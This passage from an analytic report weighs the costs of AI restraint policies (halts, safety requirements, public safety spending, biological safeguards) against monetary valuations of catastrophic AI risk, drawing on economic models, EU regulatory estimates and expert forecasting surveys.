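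Suppose the rival thinks domination would be five times as bad as a war now, so it attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If it gives each of the three beliefs a 60 percent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, the chance of domination is about 22 percent, and it attacks. An American commitment that lowered the last of these probabilities to 50 percent would reduce the chance of domination to 18 percent, and the rival would no longer gain by attacking.

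Making such a commitment believable is difficult, partly because officials may change their minds or leave office before the promise matters. Spending money to prove good intentions does not work well, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to be able to dominate its rivals later. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise reassures the rival only if the state making it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. One of their suggestions is to keep a large stock of American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. If a rival is already sure of all three beliefs, Patell and Guest expect that these measures would probably not fully reassure it.

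This argument concerns the use of AI and may not apply as well to its development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) offers some support for extending it, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Slowing down might then make opponents less likely to race, but only if fear drives them. A rival that wants economic growth, or dominance of its own, would see an American pause as an opportunity.

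### What researchers could measure

Researchers already measure the capability gap, and they could measure several of the other inputs. They could use developers' records to find out how much time safety testing takes, which would test the assumption that accepting more danger speeds up development. Governments could stage exercises in which one team hides a large training run and another looks for it, to find out how long detection takes and what it costs.

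*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. If they must stick to one choice throughout, mutual safety is an equilibrium once the maximum risk from unsafe development reaches about 52 percent, and mutual unsafety remains an equilibrium up to about 92 percent. According to the paper's title, falling behind led players to make less safe choices. A simple game is weak evidence about governments, but this result supports the assumption that a state that is behind is more tempted to race.

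How much leaders value winning, losing and surviving is much harder to measure. Asking Chinese officials would not help much, because they would have reason to encourage an American pause whether or not they meant to follow it. Their behaviour after a short American step that gave up little would be better evidence.

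## What restraint would cost a leading AI state, and who would pay

A small American step might reveal something about Beijing's intentions, but Americans would still bear its cost, which is K in the unilateral test. The EPA based its estimate of K on about 300 known ways to reduce CFC use. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and the largest losses from a halt would be products and discoveries that do not exist yet.

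Two of the agency's accounting rules also apply to AI. The first is that transfers between Americans are not costs, so K would exclude any rise in the price of existing models caused by the lack of better ones. The second is that losses to foreigners don't count, so K would also exclude losses to foreign shareholders in American AI companies and to workers in Asian chip factories.

### The cost entries

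| Cost | One-year halt | Safety requirements | Public spending on safety | Biological safeguards | Can an analyst price it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Inspections | Tests, security, paperwork | None | Filters, DNA screening | Yes, from company records |
| Delayed products | Up to a year | Weeks or months | None | Some refused requests | Roughly |
| Lost growth and investment | Possibly very large | Moderate | The budget itself | Very small | Only within a wide range |
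| Delayed medical advances | Up to a year | Weeks or months | Almost none | Some refused research requests | Only with a forecast of what new models would discover |
| Loss of position relative to rivals | Up to a year of the lead | Weeks or months | None | None | No |

Public spending is the easiest policy to cost, since its cost, K, is roughly the budget. The biological safeguards should be cheap. Developers would pay to run filters, sellers of synthetic DNA would pay to check orders, and some legitimate biologists would lose time when a model refused to help them. Companies could measure all of this from their own records. The cost of a halt is much harder to estimate, because an analyst has to separate the value of the AI people already use from the value of the models a halt would delay.

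### What AI already contributes

Spending on AI accounts for a good deal of recent American growth. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a figure the government later revised up. Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that AI could be driving around a third of US growth.

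But much of the equipment comes from abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculated that, in the revised third-quarter figures, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is more likely to employ Americans.

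None of this spending belongs in K at its full value. Investment is what companies give up now to get something later. If they stopped building data centres, the electricians, power equipment and money could go to other uses, though not immediately, and some half-finished sites would stand idle. A sudden stop could also cause a recession, which would be a cost. But an analyst who counted both the investment and the products it was meant to create would count the same loss twice.

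Productivity is a better measure because it shows whether the economy produces more from the same hours of work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, and credited AI, The Decoder reported. If AI caused the whole increase above the average, it added roughly $300 billion to $400 billion to output that year. But the data are noisy, and the boom in AI construction could explain some of the growth.

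Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a much more cautious projection, in which generative AI raises US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The 2035 figure means that AI would raise annual output by about another $45 billion each year, around an eighth of what Brynjolfsson's estimate would imply if AI caused the whole increase.

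Official output statistics also miss most of what people get from free or cheap chatbots. To measure this, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share of people who refused each sum, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50. They then multiplied:

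$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same calculation gave $116 billion for July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which continues the series, estimates $183 billion for July 2026.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user would have given up AI for a month for $11.48, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only $16 billion. On the other hand, 12 percent of users refused even $500, and the calculation caps valuations at that sum. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money that they would in fact take.

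### What a halt would delay

A halt to frontier training would leave nearly all of that $172 billion in place, because people could keep using the models they already have. The survey measured what people would lose if they had no AI at all. To estimate the cost of a halt, researchers would have to ask what people would pay to have next year's models on time, and that survey would be useful and cheap to run.

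Existing surveys suggest that the typical consumer gains fairly little from each new model. The yearly benefit to consumers rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. By the Stanford lab's method of dividing up such increases, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $20 billion from additional users and $5 billion from the two together. Better models can account for only part of the $31 billion, since people also learned to use the tools. From March to July 2026, the average valuation fell slightly even though developers kept releasing stronger models. Businesses, scientists and programmers probably gain more than the typical consumer, and the surveys do not measure what companies earn from AI.

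Existing abilities could also become cheaper during a halt, since developers could still train smaller models that match the best current one. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Prices would probably fall more slowly during a halt, because many of the savings come from research effort that developers would have shifted to safety.

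The same paper allows a rough estimate of the resources a halt would redirect. Korinek and McKelvey put US spending on AI computing at $219 billion in 2025. They estimated how much electricity AI data centres used, converted it into hours of chip time and multiplied by the price of renting each kind of chip. They had very little data on what the chips were doing, so they assumed an even split between running models for customers and developing new ones. That would mean developers used about $110 billion of computing for research and training. If development's share were between 30 and 70 percent, the figure would be between $66 billion and $153 billion. Spending had been growing by more than 140 percent a year, so the 2026 figure is probably much higher.

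Developers spent $110 billion on a year of research because they expected to earn back more, so that figure is a reasonable floor for what the research was worth to them. Society might gain more than the developers do, or less if the developers are mainly trying to take customers from each other.

Another way to estimate the cost of a halt is to move the whole path of future benefits back by a year. In the delayed world, each year brings the gain that the year before would otherwise have brought. The loss in any year is the difference between the two, and when we add up the losses, the middle terms cancel:

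total loss = yearly gain at the end of the period − yearly gain at the start

If AI would eventually raise output by 3.7 percent, as the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects for 2075, a one-year delay costs up to 3.7 percent of one year's output. With US output at about $31 trillion in 2025, that is $1.1 trillion. This assumes the discount rate equals the economy's growth rate, so the two cancel out. If the discount rate were two percentage points higher than the growth rate, the loss would be about $830 billion.

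Both figures overstate the cost of a halt to training. Most of the projected gain comes from businesses gradually adopting generative AI, and they could continue adopting existing models during the halt. If a quarter of the gain depended on models that do not exist yet, the cost would be about $290 billion. The true fraction is unknown, and it affects the result more than any other number in this calculation.

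People who expect future models to transform the economy should use a much larger gain. If those models would eventually add 20 percent to US output, a year's delay would cost about $6 trillion. They often expect more danger from AI too, so their belief that AI will become very powerful raises their estimates of both B and K.

Foreign developers would limit these losses. If Chinese companies caught up within six to twelve months of an American halt, Americans could use Chinese models for some of the work the delayed American models would have done. The faster rivals replaced the missing models, the less consumers would lose, but the halt would also remove less danger.

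Delayed medical advances should be counted separately, because a cure is worth far more than the revenue from selling it. If new models would lead to treatments that prevent 10,000 American deaths a year, and a halt delayed those treatments by a year, the delay would cost $30 billion at the $3 million per life that the EPA used in 1988. That is more than the agency's main estimate for the whole cost of ozone protection. An analyst who counts the deaths that restraint might prevent has to count these too. However, a year without new models would not necessarily delay treatments by a year. Clinical trials take several years regardless of which model was used to find the drug, and researchers could keep using existing models to find drugs during the halt.

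### What governments have calculated

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that complying with the safety requirements of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. Verifying that the covered systems meet the rules could add another 2 to 5 percent of the investment in them.

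For an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, officials estimated that the staff time needed to meet the new rules on data, record-keeping and information for users would cost about €10,000. A competent company would do about a third of this work anyway. The remaining €6,000 to €7,000 was 4 or 5 percent of the development cost. At that rate, the rules would cost about €3 billion if they applied to all AI investment in the EU, which officials expected to reach at most €65 billion. But the main rules covered only "high-risk" uses, such as AI that acts as a safety component in a product, which officials assumed made up 5 to 15 percent of the total.

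Critics put the cost far higher. The Center for Data Innovation's *How much will artificial intelligence act cost Europe* (2021) argued that the list of high-risk uses was long and the fines were heavy. Tech Monitor reported that the centre estimated a cost of more than €10 billion a year by 2025, along with a 20 percent fall in AI investment. Researchers at the think tank CEPS (2021), who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the centre had apparently applied their upper estimate to every AI system, when they expected only about 10 percent of systems to bear the cost. They were defending their own work, but they were right about the proposal's scope, which alone changes the result by a factor of ten.

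The Commission's figure may still have been too low. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million. That saving is close to the top of the earlier assessment's range for the Act's entire compliance cost. The two estimates are not fully comparable, since the second includes savings for public authorities. The Commission blamed some of the difficulty on late technical standards and guidance, which the original calculation had not allowed for. It did not carry out a new impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

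A government cannot tell from these documents whether the Act passes a cost-benefit test, because the Commission gave the costs in euros but described the benefits, such as greater safety, legal certainty and public trust, only in words. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, gave a draft of this one a negative opinion (European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*). The Commission also did not put a monetary value on a catastrophe. The Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, though it does require that people can switch certain systems off.

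The Commission asked whether the EU should legislate or leave the matter to its member states. It did not compare the effects of Europe alone having such rules with the effects of the United States and China having them too. Its cost figures do not depend on what other countries do, so they serve as an estimate of K for Europe acting alone. But it did not estimate what share of the danger Europe could remove.

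American and British leaders have relied more on general arguments about competitiveness. President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety in January 2025, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. The British government delayed a comprehensive AI bill, partly because officials worried that prescriptive rules would drive investment away. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Governments have good reason to consider lost leadership and investment, but they cannot compare these losses with the harm a rule might prevent unless they estimate them.

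The European percentages give a rough idea of what safety requirements might cost American developers. Compliance and verification together came to between 6 and 10 percent of development spending, and the same share of $110 billion is about $7 billion to $11 billion a year. This estimate could be too high, because paperwork that costs €7,000 is trivial beside the budget of a frontier model, or too low, because protecting a model from theft by a foreign government costs much more than paperwork.

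Delay would probably cost more than compliance. If safety tests held back every new model by a month, the loss would be a twelfth of that from a one-year halt, or $24 billion to $96 billion based on the Penn Wharton figures. The loss would grow if each delay also postponed the start of the next training run.

### Whether regulation weakens national security

Politicians mention loss of position more than any other cost of restraint, but nobody has credibly estimated it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments greatly overstate this cost. Abiri rejects three assumptions on which the case for sacrificing safety rules to win a race depends: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules substantially slow developers, and that getting ahead brings more security than hasty development takes away.

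Abiri cites a popular ranking, in which users vote between chatbots, as evidence against a lasting American lead. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. But percentage scores understate the American lead, which was still four to nine months on most 2026 measurements. American developers can stay ahead for years by renewing their lead every few months, even if each advance spreads quickly.

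The speed at which AI spreads could support arguments for or against restraint. If rivals can copy any advance within months, a country gains little by moving a month faster, and one that lost the lead through careful regulation could catch up by copying. But a lead of only a few months is easy to lose. Losing it would matter greatly if some future system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, because the loser might then have no chance to catch up. Abiri accepts that a year's superiority could be worth the sacrifice if it brought benefits that large.

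Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers comes mostly from other industries. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. US regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after reforms gave them more money and fixed deadlines. These examples show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that developers move faster with regulation than without it. Abiri also acknowledges an expensive failure, the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

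China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, so American developers would not be the only ones to face such rules. The assessments delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. American assessments might likewise cause a serious delay at first and a small one later. But the Chinese rules are partly about political content, so they may do little to make models safer.

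Officials and developers have made the opposing case. Vice President J.D. Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian governments were already using AI to strengthen their armed forces and spies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that the technology posed grave threats to national security, but that an American pause would hand the technology's power to adversaries. Companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. Amodei's objection applies much more to a long halt than to testing requirements. Abiri's reply is convincing mainly for the requirements, because a one-year halt could set the leading state back by up to a year however well it was designed.

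### Concentrated gains and widely shared risks

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $10 billion in total, or $2 billion each, and spare Americans $50 billion of expected harm, or about $150 per person. The companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule, while few people would campaign for it over $150. The rule might then fail even though its benefits were five times its costs. Jonathan Adler made the same objection to Sunstein's account of climate policy, and it seems to fit frontier AI well, since a handful of developers and their investors would bear the immediate cost of slowing down.

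Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion that American users gain with the main chatbot companies' worldwide consumer revenue of only about $14 billion in 2025. They also cite Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 3 percent of the total gains from major technical advances in the later twentieth century. Most of the benefit of AI in use is therefore spread widely, as is the danger. Users would have good reason to resist a ban on existing models. But a halt to training would take nothing away from them at first, and most would probably not notice a missing model, while the companies that had planned to sell it would be affected immediately.

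The companies' requests to the White House in early 2025 mostly match what the argument predicts. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned that state rules could weaken the economy and national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, which a company opposed to all oversight would have little reason to request.

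It is harder to establish whether such requests change policy. Trump revoked the earlier safety order in January, two months before the companies submitted their proposals, so the proposals cannot have caused that decision, though earlier lobbying might have. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, more than most industries could hope for, but it did not become law. The EU passed its AI Act and then proposed to soften it after consulting businesses. Organised companies evidently have influence, but they do not always win. Some politicians oppose regulation because they sincerely fear China, and might do so without any lobbying.

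CFC producers dropped their opposition once they could expect a world market for substitutes. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent product to sell, unless customers become willing to pay substantially more for models that have passed strict safety tests. A government could change developers' incentives by buying only models that have passed such tests, or by making developers liable for the harm their models cause.

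The policies would also burden different people. Taxpayers would fund public research, in amounts too small for most to notice. Developers would pay for safety tests and pass some of the cost on to customers. A halt would first hurt shareholders, AI researchers and the builders of data centres, and later the patients and workers who would have benefited from better models. Many of those patients and workers do not know that they would lose out, so they are as hard to organise as the people a halt would protect.

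### The costs beside those of ozone protection

The EPA estimated that cutting CFCs and halons would cost $21 billion to $40 billion in 1985 dollars. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, so that is about $60 billion to $120 billion today. The U.S. economy has grown faster than prices, from about $4.3 trillion of yearly output in 1985 to $31 trillion in 2025. The EPA's estimate was 0.5 to 0.9 percent of a year's output, which would be $150 billion to $285 billion in the 2025 economy. Comparing shares of output is fairer because it shows how large the burden would be for the country paying.

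The table uses 2025 spending on computing, and the AI figures exclude medical delays and loss of position. The table also omits biological safeguards because estimating their cost requires company records.

| Policy | Cost (billions of dollars) | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone protection, scaled to the 2025 economy | 150 to 285 | 0.5 to 0.9% |
| Public safety research equal to 1% of spending on AI computing, five years | 11 | 0.04% |
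| Safety requirements, five years, compliance only | 33 to 55 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Safety requirements that also delay models by a month | 57 to 151 | 0.2 to 0.5% |
| One-year halt, if a quarter of the Penn Wharton gain depends on new models | 290 | 0.9% |
| One-year halt, if all of it does | 1,100 | 3.7% |
| One-year halt, if new models would eventually add 20% to output | 6,200 | 20% |

Safety research and testing requirements would probably cost less than ozone protection was expected to. A one-year halt could cost about as much as the EPA's higher estimate for ozone protection, or more than twenty times as much, depending on what the next models would have achieved.

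The halt would also last only one year, while the EPA's cost figure covered controls that would last well over a century. Spread evenly over a hundred years at the agency's 2 percent discount rate, that cost comes to between 0.01 and 0.02 percent of 1985 output a year. Even the cheapest halt in the table would cost at least forty times that share.

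## Putting a money value on catastrophic harm from AI

The most expensive halt in the last table, at $6.2 trillion, would cost less than a fifth of what Americans would gain if it removed a 1 percent risk of killing them all. The calculation comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. US agencies now value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so for each person, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth:

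1% × $10 million = $100,000

This $100,000 per person is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. For 340 million Americans, it comes to $34 trillion. The value of $10 million per life is only slightly higher than the $3 million the EPA used in 1988, which is about $9 million after inflation.

The multiplication takes the method beyond its usual range. Officials usually work out the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one. The larger sum is more plausible if people pay it over 20 years, at $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per head.

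Jones supports the figure by comparing it with what the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of a year's output as people limited their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. But the pandemic was short, and as Jones accepts, there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount to lose. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves directly, whereas a taxpayer who funds AI safety research gets almost no extra protection from their own contribution. The comparison shows that a rich country can make a sacrifice of this size, but not that it would be worth making to reduce the risk from AI.

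### Jones's model of safety spending

To find out how much a country should spend, Jones imagines a society that divides its output between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. It chooses the amount of safety spending that maximises:

satisfaction from consumption now + (1 − risk of extinction) × value of life afterwards

In the main example, the danger comes once, after ten years. Without any spending, the risk is 1 percent. Half of this risk is removable, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The risk that remains is therefore:

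0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

Here n is total safety spending, measured in years of output. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at 180 years of current consumption, then reduces this to about 120 to account for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes. The main example gives no weight to people not yet born.

| Change to the main example | Best spending, as a share of output each year |
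|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main example, the best share falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the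 risk.

These shares appear to be much too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of output. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 of a year's output, so the recommended spending would cost more than twice as much as it could gain. The equations seem to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

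With all ten years of cost included, the best share is 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, the first dollar would bring only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best share would be zero. This correction does not affect the basic figure of $100,000 per person.

The right amount to spend also remains unsettled, because nobody knows how effective the spending would be. If removing half of the removable risk took a tenth of a year's output instead of a whole year's, the best share to spend at a 1 percent risk would be about 2 percent of output a year. The first extra dollars could well be that effective, since safety research is still a small field. Stanford GSB (2026) quoted Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and reported a recommendation of at least 1 percent of output. That recommendation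 may be correct, but only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective than the main example assumes.

Jones also treats society as a single decision-maker, with no competing companies and no rival state, so one country's spending acts on all of the removable risk. An analyst applying the model to the United States would have to multiply the benefit by *a*, the share of that risk the country can remove by acting alone.

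### The case for government spending on prevention

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they estimate a 17 percent chance of one over a century, with AI as the largest source of risk. If the chance is the same every decade, an American has about a 1 percent risk of dying in one in the next ten years, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

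They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
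3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes ten years from now, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test on cautious assumptions. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a fall in risk of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

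The weakest input is the fall in risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that, across a thousand worlds that fit what we know about our own, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This seems plausible, but it is a single judgement about a package of very different measures. Most of the money would go to preparing for pandemics, and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures have separate support, because they would repay their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 by 0.2 percentage points. The AI spending has no comparable record to support it.

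This calculation is close to a unilateral test, because it estimates what American spending would achieve and counts only American lives. Shulman and Thornley also describe a measure that would fail the test, a 0.1-point reduction costing $1 trillion. On their cautious assumptions, this would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

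### How much risk faster growth could justify

AI could also make people much richer, so a government might accept some danger in return. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a government acting for everyone should accept if the alternative is never to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. In their calculation, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without such AI and by as much as 30 percent a year with it, provided that people survive.

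The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure satisfaction from consumption, C, as:

(C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. The larger θ is, the less a rich person gains from becoming richer. When θ is 1, satisfaction equals the logarithm of C, which rises without limit, but when θ is 1.5, satisfaction can never exceed 2. The table shows the highest acceptable risk at a discount rate of 3 percent.

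| θ | AI raises growth to 5% a year | AI raises growth to 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which fits most studies of individuals' behaviour, and conclude that society should accept a risk of no more than 0.28 percent. But this figure relies on an odd starting point. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, that minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. People who consume so far above the minimum are already almost as satisfied as the formula allows, so growth is worth very little to them. A life is then worth about 14,000 years of consumption, compared with the 180 that Jones uses.

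If people consume about 12 times the minimum instead, the value of a life falls to 180 years of consumption. At a θ of 1.5, the acceptable risk then rises to about 18 percent with growth of 30 percent a year and about 8 percent with growth of 5 percent a year. The acceptable risk is very sensitive to θ, as Growiec and Prettner say, but their 0.28 percent should not serve as a safety standard.

They also find that, when θ is 1, people would permanently give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds because, in their example, seven or eight years of growth at 30 percent would make up the loss.

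A lower discount rate strengthened the case for ozone protection but can weaken the case for AI safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model, extinction comes at once, while most of the gains from growth come later. When θ is 1 and growth is 30 percent, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 percent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 69 percent.

Longer lives are a better reason than wealth to accept danger, because additional years of life do not lose their value in the way that additional consumption does. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what one-off risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, and found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. For example, if AI cured enough diseases to raise someone's remaining years of life from 40 to 60, that person would gain life expectancy by accepting any risk of immediate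 death below one third.

This argument is much stronger against never building advanced AI than against building it later. A forum post on Jones's paper, *The AI Dilemma*, adds economic growth from other sources and the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. About 3 million Americans, or 0.9 percent of the population, die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths. The delay would still save more American lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.45 percentage points. McAleese's guess that each year of safety research lowers that chance by one point would meet this threshold, and most treatments would probably arrive too gradually to halve deaths in their first year.

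### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, so researchers ask people who have thought about it. In the largest survey that Jones cites, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and the averages were above 10 percent. Existential risk in such surveys usually includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so an analyst cannot treat the whole figure as a risk of death. AI researchers are also not necessarily good at forecasting how AI will affect society.

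The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. They exchanged arguments and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasion, but the two groups still disagreed. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

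*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026, that asked a panel of experts to consider two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the panel's median estimates of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

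| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst has to convert these figures into a risk of death before using them. A 5 percent chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity gives each person a risk of between 0.5 and 5 percent. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, removing that risk would be worth between $50,000 and $500,000 to each of them before discounting. Jones's main example, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years, is much more pessimistic than the slow scenario. It roughly matches the rapid scenario only if a typical catastrophe would kill most people.

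The rapid scenario probably deserves more weight than forecasters have given it, because they have tended to underestimate progress in AI. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same experts did not expect AI to outperform skilled professionals in nearly all non-physical work until about 2050.

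Past accuracy does not show whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 tournament questions with answers by mid-2025. Accuracy about the next three years is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

More discussion does not necessarily resolve the disagreement either. In another project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, avoiding it would be worth $2 million per American on the first estimate and $12,000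 on the second. A valuation therefore needs a method for handling disputed probabilities as well as a value of life.

Breaking the probability of catastrophe into steps can show what people disagree about. Growiec and Prettner use four: AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, it takes over important decisions, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or they come to conflict with it later. Catastrophe requires the first two and at least one of the last two, so if each has a 50 percent chance, the total probability is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts about each step. Such a survey would help put a value on particular policies, since a halt and a safety test affect different steps.

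### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Forecasts of epidemics are more useful for costing a policy, because they cover a single year and some estimate the effect of safeguards. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

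The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They estimated the yearly risk in that world at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with two safeguards. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and prevent users from getting around the models' protections, and companies selling synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders.

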